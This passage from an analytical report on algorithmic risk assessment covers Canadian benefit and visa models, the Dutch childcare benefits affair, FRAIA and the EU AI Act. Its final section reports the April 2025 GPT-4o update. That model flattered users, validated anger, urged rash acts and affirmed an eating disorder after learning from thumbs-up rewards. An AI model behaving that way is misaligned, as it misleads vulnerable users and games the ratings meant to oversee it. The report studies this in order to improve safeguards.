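The assessment does not support an estimate that 30,000 people a year (10% of 300,000) lose money. The 300,000 are all the recalculations that the programme generates, while the model handles only terminated or dormant claims, and the department does not say how many of these claims it expected to close. The 90% figure is also ambiguous.

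Imagine that the model examines 100,000 recalculations, of which 70,000 would change nothing, 15,000 would raise the benefit and 15,000 would lower it. These numbers are invented. The number of people who wrongly miss an increase then depends on what the department meant by 90%:

| Possible meaning of "90%" | People who could wrongly miss an increase |
|---|---|
| The model recognises 90% of the claims that are truly unchanged | 0 to 15,000 |
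| 90% of the 70,000 claims that it labels "no change" are truly unchanged | 0 to 7,000 |
| 90% of all its predictions are correct | 0 to 10,000 |

The first meaning fits the department's wording best but is the least informative about harm. It describes how well the model handles people who had nothing to gain or lose from a recalculation, and doesn't show how often the model misses someone who was owed money. Even under the second meaning, some of the wrongly closed cases would be overpayments, where the mistake favours the claimant.

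The amount of each loss is also missing. An underpayment of $5 a week for 10 weeks totals $50, while one of $60 a week for 30 weeks totals $1,800. The error rate could also be much higher than average among people with irregular work or several employers, whose claims may be harder to predict.

The assessment also does not show that claimants were worse off on balance. Without the model, their cases would have waited in the backlog, and the model may have moved many people who were owed money to the front of the queue. A fair test would compare the underpayments officers find with the model to those they would have found without it in the same working hours. The department reported no such comparison, and wrote that there were no trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's aims. But closing cases without a full review saves time and causes some errors, as the department's own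 worst case shows.

Two controls could reduce the losses. Officers check a random sample of the cases that the model marks as unchanged, and they do the recalculation if a claimant asks about the file. The second control helps only claimants who suspect a mistake, and Level I did not require the department to tell them that a model was involved. The term "reversible" therefore understates the harm, because a claimant who never learns of an underpayment can lose the money permanently even though the department could correct it at any time.

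The random checks are more promising because they could supply the missing number. If officers checked 1,000 closed cases and found 30 people who were owed an increase, the department could estimate the rate at 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. It could then estimate the total underpayment by multiplying this rate by the number of closed cases and the average underpayment. A small trial before launch, with officers recalculating every case the model selected for closure, would have produced the same evidence earlier. No scored question in that version required an error rate, the number of people affected or the size of a typical loss.

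### How many assessments departments publish

Departments published few assessments at first. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early Research Money article about the directive, cited a *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, written by researchers for The Conversation, later reported 18. By August 2024, Kaye found 22, nearly half from the immigration department.

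In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 institutions. Many of these systems do not make or support administrative decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% serve internal users and 44% are still in development. Comparing the 409 entries with the 22 assessments would therefore exaggerate how many assessments are missing. To measure compliance, someone would have to go through the register and decide which systems the directive covers.

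That would still miss systems that no department had documented. The government compiled the register from existing records, including the impact assessments, requests for information and answers to questions in Parliament. The register includes only 42 institutions, although there are more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

The entries also contain little information about risk. Das and colleagues found that about a quarter did not specify the data the system used. Some entries described a system as a pilot or an experiment, but others mentioned no limitations or errors, even for tasks such as classification where mistakes are certain. Few explained how staff learn to recognise a wrong output. The findings rest on the researchers' reading of the entries, without a measure of agreement between coders. They concern what departments disclosed, not how the systems performed.

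Departments have had little outside pressure to do better. Deshaies told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality, and that departments tended to produce stronger ones when they worked with the Secretariat's team. They did not have to do so. IT staff had often completed the early assessments without help from lawyers or specialists in the service concerned. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada stated in *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a written question from a member of Parliament, that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. This is weak evidence of good assessments if nobody checks them closely. The 2024 proposals would have required each department, before launching a system, to send the Secretariat an approved summary of how the system was fair, effective and in line with the directive.

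Publishing the assessments has still been useful. According to Kaye, the immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information about the systems that affect the clients of William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process. One assessment came with an analysis by gender and age, which helped lawyers learn that travel history and country of origin influenced how a system sorted applicants for a youth work programme. Readers can see the inconsistencies in the Employment Insurance assessment only because every answer was published.

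Published answers can also make a low level look surprising. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic impact assessment using artificial intelligence AI to automate candidate evaluations* gave a raw score of 33 to a system that analyses text and speech from job applicants. The system's 37 mitigation points reduced the score to 28, which put it in Level I, where decisions may go ahead without direct human involvement.

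### Visa applicants and the harm of waiting

The immigration department also uses a model to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The model can automatically approve an applicant's eligibility in simple cases, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether each approved applicant is admissible. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment of this model with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

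The assessment put the model in Level II but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the model only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows existing law. Officers do not see the model's rules, so the rules should not sway them when they consider a refusal. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, which left little room to describe applicants' circumstances.

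Applicants compared experiences on Reddit to try to work out how long they would wait and why officers had refused them. Some reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. One woman, due to give birth in November, wanted her parents with her for the birth. Officers had already refused them a visa once, and she feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Even an approval would have been of little use to her if it came after the birth.

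For their visa study, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but only about 5% dealt specifically with temporary visas, and people who post about visas are probably more likely than others to have had trouble. The posts also cannot show that the model caused any delay or refusal. Officers made the refusals, and the model may have shortened the average wait by approving simple cases quickly.

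Sorting can still harm people whom the model never refuses. People with complex applications could wait longer if managers move officers to the fast group, or cut the number of officers because the model saves time. If simple applications go through faster while officers work at the same pace, the complex ones may wait no longer than before. The questionnaire focuses on the effects of a decision, which makes it easy to overlook the wait beforehand. A review by the National Research Council, required at Level II, dealt mainly with how the department had built and tested the model, and praised its choice of a simple decision tree. To find out whether sorting harmed anyone, the department could publish waiting times for each group of applications from before and after it introduced the model.

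## Financial harm: the Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority also used a model to sort applications for its officials, here for childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households received. The model was one part of an affair in which officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money that many could not repay. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

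### How the model selected applications

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, described the model in July 2020 in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority's benefits department began using the model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared new applications with them on dozens of indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 1. Each month, officers checked the 100 applications with the highest scores by hand. The department also stated that officers in principle checked every application above 0.8, which could be more than 100.

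One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The head of the department told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score alone. The data protection authority confirmed that the model used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The tax authority said the model had used it since 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier training. The department dropped the indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

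Nationality was a poor indicator of whether a parent was entitled to the benefit. A foreign parent's entitlement depends partly on lawful residence, which none of the indicators measured. The data protection authority concluded that the department could have used a less intrusive method and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory.

Officers could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they couldn't tell whether a file had been selected because of a long journey to the nursery or a foreign passport. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and the head of the department did not correct this until April 2019. An assessor who had relied on the department's answers without asking for the list of indicators would have recorded that nationality was not used.

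The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the minister accepted the findings and said the department had added the indicator because of what earlier checks had found. Those checks were weak grounds for adding it, because if officers had checked foreign parents more often or more strictly, they would have found more errors among them even if all parents made errors at the same rate.

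### What the model caused

The head of the department told investigators that the model was meant to prevent large repayments by catching errors before the money went out. Its direct effects were modest. When it selected an application, the department could delay payment and ask the parent for evidence. If the officer was satisfied, the parent received the benefit with any arrears. The worst losses came from later steps:

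| Step | Main cause |
|---|---|
| An officer checks the application | The model's score, or a separate fraud investigation |
| Payment waits while the parent looks for evidence | The department's procedure |
| The officer decides that the parent had no right to the benefit | The officer's judgement and the rules on evidence |
| The parent has to repay a whole year's benefit or more | The law, as the department and the courts applied it |
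| The parent falls into debt | The size of the demand and the way the department collected it |

Dutch law made large repayments possible before the model existed. Since 2005 the department has paid the benefit in advance, before it can check the claim, and has recovered any excess later, usually much later. By then most parents have passed the money on to a nursery or childminder. Until October 2019 the department also treated entitlement as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court accepted this. A parent who could prove they had paid all but a small part of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the entire year.

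Officials added to the harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the national ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the department's approach was disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee, which found that the department had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. Politicians had pressed for action against fraud since 2011, and pressed harder after a criminal gang collected benefits in the names of people it had brought from Bulgaria. In 2013 the tax authority set up a separate team to pursue organised fraud, which mostly investigated childcare organisations. This team, too, looked up parents' nationalities, and it did not need the model to do so.

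The number of applications the model could select also suggests that it cannot account for most of the cases. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected at most 8,400 families in seven years, and the government has recognised roughly 42,000 parents as victims. The true number selected may have been higher because of the 0.8 rule, but it would have had to be five times as high to account for all the victims.

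In ISO 14971 terms, the model affected P1, the probability that a family came under investigation. The law and the officials largely determined P2, the probability that an investigation led to harm, and how severe that harm was. Removing nationality from the model made the selection fairer, but the same number of families still faced an investigation that could ruin them. A rule that limited repayment to the amount in error would have protected every family, no matter how the department selected them.

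### Families and compensation

In March 2026, the Dutch government gave the senate totals for the compensation scheme (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 69,500 parents had applied, and the government had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000. The average across all recognised victims was about €40,400, so the 40% who received more than the minimum averaged about €56,000. Dividing the total paid by the overall average implies that roughly 42,000 parents received compensation.

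These payments are a poor measure of the harm, since most parents received the same flat amount. When asked how often compensation had exceeded the actual damage, the government replied with the amounts it had paid. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC learned from seven sources and internal documents that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. If so, the affair could have seriously harmed half as many families as the official figure suggests.

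Other parents lost more than the standard payment covers. The state secretary for finance acknowledged in a letter to the lower house, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), that these parents had been waiting a long time for a full settlement. In September, a foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). It needed to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027, and at the slower rate the work would continue into 2029. In October, the state secretary told parliament by letter that the 2027 target was still under pressure (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

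### What "economic loss" leaves out

Suppose an assessor in 2013 had listed only one harm for this model, "economic loss", and rated it "moderate". The entry would have been true, but it would not have warned anyone of what happened.

A mother takes home €2,200 a month. Her nursery charges €1,000 a month, of which the benefit covers €850 and she pays €150. She can prove payment of all but €600 of one year's fees. A proportionate correction would take back 85% of that €600, or €510. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to repay the whole year's benefit of €10,200, 20 times as much. If the department finds similar gaps in each of three years, she owes €30,600.

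First, the entry omits the size of the demand relative to income. The demand equals almost 14 months of this mother's pay, whereas a wealthy household could pay it from savings. The same €30,600 spread over 6,120 families would cost each of them €5. An assessor who records only the total cannot tell these cases apart.

The duration of the harm is also missing. If the mother can spare €150 a month, she will need 17 years to repay the debt, even without interest, and her daughter may have left school by then.

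The entry also omits whether the harm is reversible. As with Canada's Employment Insurance model, correcting a payment may not restore what the person lost because of the mistake. The state can refund €30,600 with interest ten years later, but it cannot return a home the family had to sell or the years the parents spent in debt.

Finally, debt leads to further harms. If the department also stops the benefit, the mother has to pay €1,000 a month for the nursery instead of €150. She may have to give up the nursery, and then her job, which makes the debt harder to repay. In the real affair, parents lost homes and jobs, relationships broke down, and people became ill from the strain. The people the Dutch state now tries to help include children, former partners and bereaved relatives as well as the parents. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m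 juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) also mentions a separate scheme for parents' debts, which had dealt with nearly all its applications.

The legal consequences for children are still emerging. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), have asked the government about the ruling. No child had applied for the benefit, so an assessor who considered only applicants would have missed the harm to children.

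A better entry might read: "A family may have to repay several years of benefit at once, which could exceed a year's income and take more than ten years to pay off. Further harms are likely to include loss of childcare, job or home, and effects on children." Anyone who knew the repayment rules could have written this in 2013 without any data from the model. It would also have drawn attention to the best control, a limit on repayments.

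### The Dutch rights assessment

In 2021 Utrecht University published the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which it had developed for the Dutch interior ministry. Government organisations can use it before they build or buy an algorithm, or to review one already in use. A team from different professions discusses the questions together and writes down its answers. The form has four parts:

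- Part 1 asks why the organisation wants the algorithm, which public values it should serve and what legal basis it has.
- Part 2 asks what goes into the system, first the data and their quality, then the type of algorithm, its accuracy and how far people can explain its results.
- Part 3 asks how staff will use the output, including what decisions follow from it, who can overrule it and how the organisation will monitor the effects.
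- Part 4 asks which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and how seriously, whether it achieves its purpose, whether a less harmful method exists, and whether the benefits justify the interference.

A team that applied these questions to the benefits model would probably have found the nationality indicator when answering Part 2. In Part 3, it would have found that officers could not see the reasons for a score. The repayment rule would have been easier to miss because it is in the law, not the algorithm. To find it, the team would have had to ask what happens to a parent after the officer's decision.

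*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a pilot commissioned by the interior ministry. The pilot covered 15 projects, one of them still unfinished. The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so it admitted other organisations, including the tax authority. The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually over three days, plus half an hour each for preparation and evaluation. Between 3 and 20 people attended each session, and Straatman and colleagues recommend 4 to 8.

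Initially sceptical participants came away with a better opinion of the method. They valued hearing from colleagues in other professions, and one organisation said the discussion had revealed problems it needed to act on, including some outside the project. External developers found the sessions instructive but warned that they would charge clients for the time. In some projects the team found no interference with fundamental rights but found ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible. Straatman and colleagues warn that the form does not automatically catch such problems. It could miss an ordinary billing error that leaves a family in debt, for example, if the team does not connect the error to a particular right.

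The participants also complained that the process took a long time, that some questions were irrelevant or unclear, and that much of the form repeated the data protection assessment they already had to complete. They could not tell when an answer was good enough, and some struggled even to decide whether a technology was an algorithm. The two organisations that led the sessions disagreed about how thorough they should be. Supervisors from the government's ICT guild often wanted to examine data quality or performance more closely and ran out of time, while those from Utrecht University thought the participants' own organisation should do this afterwards.

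The pilot's discussions were encouraging, but it provides little evidence about harm. Straatman and colleagues do not report how many algorithms the organisations changed or abandoned. Almost all the algorithms were already built or in use, so the teams were mostly checking past decisions. The organisations had also volunteered, so very controversial systems were less likely to be included. Five hours seems enough time to notice that an algorithm uses a nationality indicator, but not to find out how many families an error would push into debt.

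### "Reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. Article 9 requires providers to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also estimate the risks that may arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse, take account of data collected after release, adopt controls and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must repeat this work throughout the system's life and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

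The Act defines foreseeable misuse much as ISO 14971 does, but adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems. Officers could misuse the benefits model by treating a high score as a sign of fraud. The model learned to recognise incorrect applications, and a parent can make a mistake without intending to cheat. This misuse was easy to predict in a department under pressure to catch fraudsters.

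The Act does not define a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, but the natural reading is that it means one a competent provider could have anticipated, so failing to consider a risk does not excuse a team. The large repayment demands in the Dutch case were clearly foreseeable, because the model's stated purpose was to prevent them. Discrimination was foreseeable once somebody added nationality as an indicator. Harsh treatment by officials was arguably a known risk after the ombudsman's report in 2017, more than a year before the department removed the indicator. A provider could also have predicted that heavy debt would damage some families, though not that a particular family would break up.

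Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information for its users. A provider cannot change the law on repayments, so it could argue that the article does not cover the risk of that law ruining families.

Article 27 partly closes this gap because it applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. As Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, public bodies, private providers of public services and some other deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The assessment must include:

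- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure

The first and fourth items matter most in cases like the Dutch one. A deployer that describes its whole process would have to include what happens after an officer rejects a claim, and writing only "economic loss" would hardly count as naming a specific risk of harm. But the Act sets no severity scale, and a lenient reader could still accept a short answer. Straatman and colleagues expect that FRAIA could meet at least part of this duty.

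Both articles were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed that date to 2 December 2027.

### Rating risks to rights

Neither article explains how to rate a risk to a right. Ferrigno and colleagues propose a method that borrows four factors from climate science: the hazard, the people or interests exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response, which is the set of measures that counter the hazard. Likelihood depends on the hazard and the response. Severity depends on how intense the hazard is, what is exposed and how vulnerable the people are. For the benefits model, the hazard would include the nationality indicator, and the exposed interests would include equal treatment and family income. Low savings would increase vulnerability, and the right to appeal would be part of the response. Including vulnerability is an advantage because it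 makes the assessor consider how the same debt affects different families.

The assessor then weighs the risk against the system's benefits. Ferrigno and colleagues do this by dividing the system's use into scenarios, ranking the relevant rights in each one, and recording which rights the scenario promotes and which it "demotes", or holds back. They also outline a score in which the right in position x on a list of y rights has the weight y/x. The assessor adds the weights of the rights that the scenario promotes and subtracts the weights of those it demotes. A higher result means a lower legal risk.

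Suppose a benefits system discriminates but upholds every other right on the assessor's list, and non-discrimination ranks first. With three rights, the weights are 3, 1.5 and 1. The two upheld rights add up to 2.5, less than the 3 points for discrimination, so the score is negative. If the assessor adds a fourth right at the bottom of the list, the weights become 4, 2, 1.33 and 1. The three upheld rights then add up to 4.33, more than the 4 points for discrimination. The score turns positive, although nothing has changed for the people who suffer the discrimination. Ferrigno and colleagues present the score as a heuristic and plan a fuller model, but the example shows the danger of doing arithmetic with ranks.

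Any such weighing also faces an objection in principle. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a person's right should normally override the argument that violating it would benefit everyone else. On this view, faster payments to half a million households could not justify treating foreign parents as suspects, however large the saving. Weighing the two against each other favors the majority, because many small benefits can outweigh a severe wrong to a few people.

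Ferrigno and colleagues assume that fundamental rights are not absolute and can conflict. European law partly supports this. It forbids torture without exception, but allows authorities to limit rights such as privacy if the measure has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and does no disproportionate harm. Ferrigno and colleagues include these tests in their account of balancing, but not in their numerical score.

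Applying the tests in order answers much of the objection, because a measure that fails an early test is rejected before the assessor weighs its benefits. The nationality indicator failed the necessity test because the department could have checked lawful residence instead. An assessor who applied that test first would have had grounds to remove the indicator without having to weigh discrimination against a faster benefits system.

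## Psychological harm: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Unlike the Dutch tax authority, OpenAI had checked its model in several ways, and some of its testers had sensed a problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway. It is a company's account of its own mistake, but it is detailed enough to reconstruct the decision.

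This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which a model can win by exploiting its raters' quirks instead of answering better. According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-4o not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

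### The checks before release

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model, and then put that model through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
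| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users can get dangerous help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
| Small user trials (A/B tests) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

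Only the safety evaluations could block a release by themselves. They dealt mainly with people who set out to do harm, whereas sycophancy mostly endangers people who ask for advice in good faith. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the instructions for the spot checks did not mention it. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

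OpenAI had good results from automated tests and user trials, and a vague warning from its expert testers. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers the company's biggest mistake to be putting those results ahead of the expert testers' warning.

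### How thumbs-up ratings taught the model to flatter

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated responses more likely. Some signals reward correct answers, and others reward safe answers or answers that follow the Model Spec. The resulting model depends on how much weight each signal carries.

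The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks whether to cut off contact. The model can write a balanced reply or one that takes the user's side. The primary signal gives the balanced reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to the thumbs signal, the rewards are:

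Balanced reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two replies score the same when w is one third. When w is 0.2, the balanced reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, and when w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A small change in w can therefore reverse which reply the training encourages.

The example also suggests why testing each change separately was not enough. Suppose that two changes each move 0.2 of the weight towards signals that favour agreement. Either one alone leaves the balanced reply ahead, but together they put the flattering reply ahead. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that looked beneficial individually may together have made the model more sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some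 cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Four days in use

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

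The company's first public statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The longer account followed on 2 May and contained more specific promises:

- to let problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good
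- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- to give more weight to spot checks in the final decision
- to offer some models first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback
- to improve the offline evaluations and user trials
- to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations

OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update harmed, and such an estimate would be hard to make. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even a rare effect could have reached many people in four days. But most conversations were about things like code or recipes, where flattery is at worst a nuisance.

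### The missing entry

In the terms of a risk assessment, OpenAI knew about a hazard and had no entry for it. Before the launch, an assessor could have written one like this:

| Part of the entry | The April update |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model praises or agrees with users who are mistaken, angry or planning something rash |
| Hazardous situation | Someone who is unwell or facing a serious decision relies on the reply |
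| Possible harms | A broken relationship, lost savings, stopping medication, a worsening delusion, self-harm |
| Severity | Minor for most users, fatal at worst |
| Likelihood | Unknown; some testers think that the model is slightly off |
| Test | Give the old and new models the same prompts and compare how often each one sides with a user who is wrong |
| Condition for release | The new model is no more sycophantic than the old one |

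The test would have been small. If the old model gave sycophantic replies to 10% of such prompts and the new one to 20%, a test with about 200 prompts per model would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Staff would have needed to agree on what counts as sycophantic, which is harder than marking a maths answer. But they would have been looking for a large change between two versions, and could have compared the replies side by side.

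Such a test would have measured only P1, how often the hazard occurs, and could not have predicted how many users would be harmed. That number hardly matters for this decision, because a sharp rise in a hazard that can contribute to a suicide is reason enough to delay a routine update.

Writing the condition for release in advance, as ISO 14971 requires, would also have prevented better coding scores from compensating for a failed condition on sycophancy. Without such a condition, OpenAI weighed all the results together, so strong results in some areas could offset a warning in another, as they can in Canada's point total.

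### Why favourable ratings were weak evidence

The user trial was flawed because OpenAI had trained the update partly to win thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably pass such a trial.

A good trial result could even have been a reason to suspect sycophancy more. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that trial users like 80 of those 100, because flattery is pleasant, and 540 of the other 900. Then 80 of the 620 updates they like are sycophantic, so a good result raises the chance of sycophancy slightly, from 10% to 13%. Now suppose that, among the updates users like, expert testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic ones (40) and a tenth of the others (54). If users like an update but testers feel uneasy about it, the chance that it is sycophantic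 is 40 in 94, or 43%.

All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how often testers raise false alarms. If they feel uneasy about nearly every new model, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. That is the best defence of OpenAI's decision. A company that stopped a release whenever someone disliked the model's tone would never release anything, and a trial at least records what real users do. The warning was also vague, and its connection to sycophancy seems this clear only in hindsight.

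Still, OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to ask the uneasy testers for examples and follow them up. Users would only have waited a little longer for a modest improvement to a product they already had. Australia's rule that assessors record the higher rating when they disagree would also have supported a delay, since it makes disagreement a reason to look further.

### How many users show signs of distress

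Six months after the update, OpenAI published its first estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as percentages of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. The estimate for suicidal planning in 2025 was 0.15%, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

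| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1 billion at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The figures in the last column are accurate only if the percentages have not changed, and they may have. The rows do not add up to a total because one person can show several signs.

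Because these cases are rare, small errors in detection can greatly change the estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would flag about 800,000 people out of 800 million, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, but it did not publish the detector's error rates alongside the estimates. The detector also misses people, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

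Others tend to drop OpenAI's qualifications when they repeat its numbers. Bentley et al. (2026), for example, write that roughly 1.2 million weekly users indicate a suicide plan or intent, whereas OpenAI wrote of indicators of potential planning or intent.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but many times larger if many of them were different people each week. An assessor needs to know which is the case, because a brief crisis and a year of daily conversations about suicide call for different controls.

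The estimates measure exposure, not injuries. To estimate injuries, an assessor would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to these people (P1) and how often that leads to harm (P2). OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, gave about 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in live conversations about suicide and self-harm than the August 2025 version. It did not publish the starting rate. If 1% of the 1.2 million people had been receiving such a response each week, the improvement would have cut their number from 12,000 to 4,200, or from 120,000 to 42,000 if the share had been 10%.

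### Which studies show cause

OpenAI's percentages cannot show that ChatGPT makes anyone ill. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts existed long before chatbots, and people who suffer from them may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. Some may feel better afterwards. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to compare similar people who had different experiences, preferably assigned at random.

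OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran such a trial before the April update. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing. This made nine randomly assigned groups of about 109 people each.

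People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is the trial's best-known result, but it does not show that chatting caused these problems. Participants chose how long to chat, and loneliness may have led people to chat more. Comparisons between the assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and their results were mixed. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

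Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not measure the effect of using one compared with not using one. It was also far too small to detect the most serious harms. If 0.07% of its participants had developed signs of psychosis, that would have been less than one person.

The evidence on the effects of sycophancy itself is stronger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Because the experiments assigned the answers at random, these differences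 are effects of the sycophancy.

The experiments measured attitudes shortly after a conversation, so they do not show that sycophancy ends friendships or causes illness. They are directly relevant to OpenAI's user trial, however, because people preferred the version that was worse for them. A developer therefore cannot rely on ratings to detect this harm.

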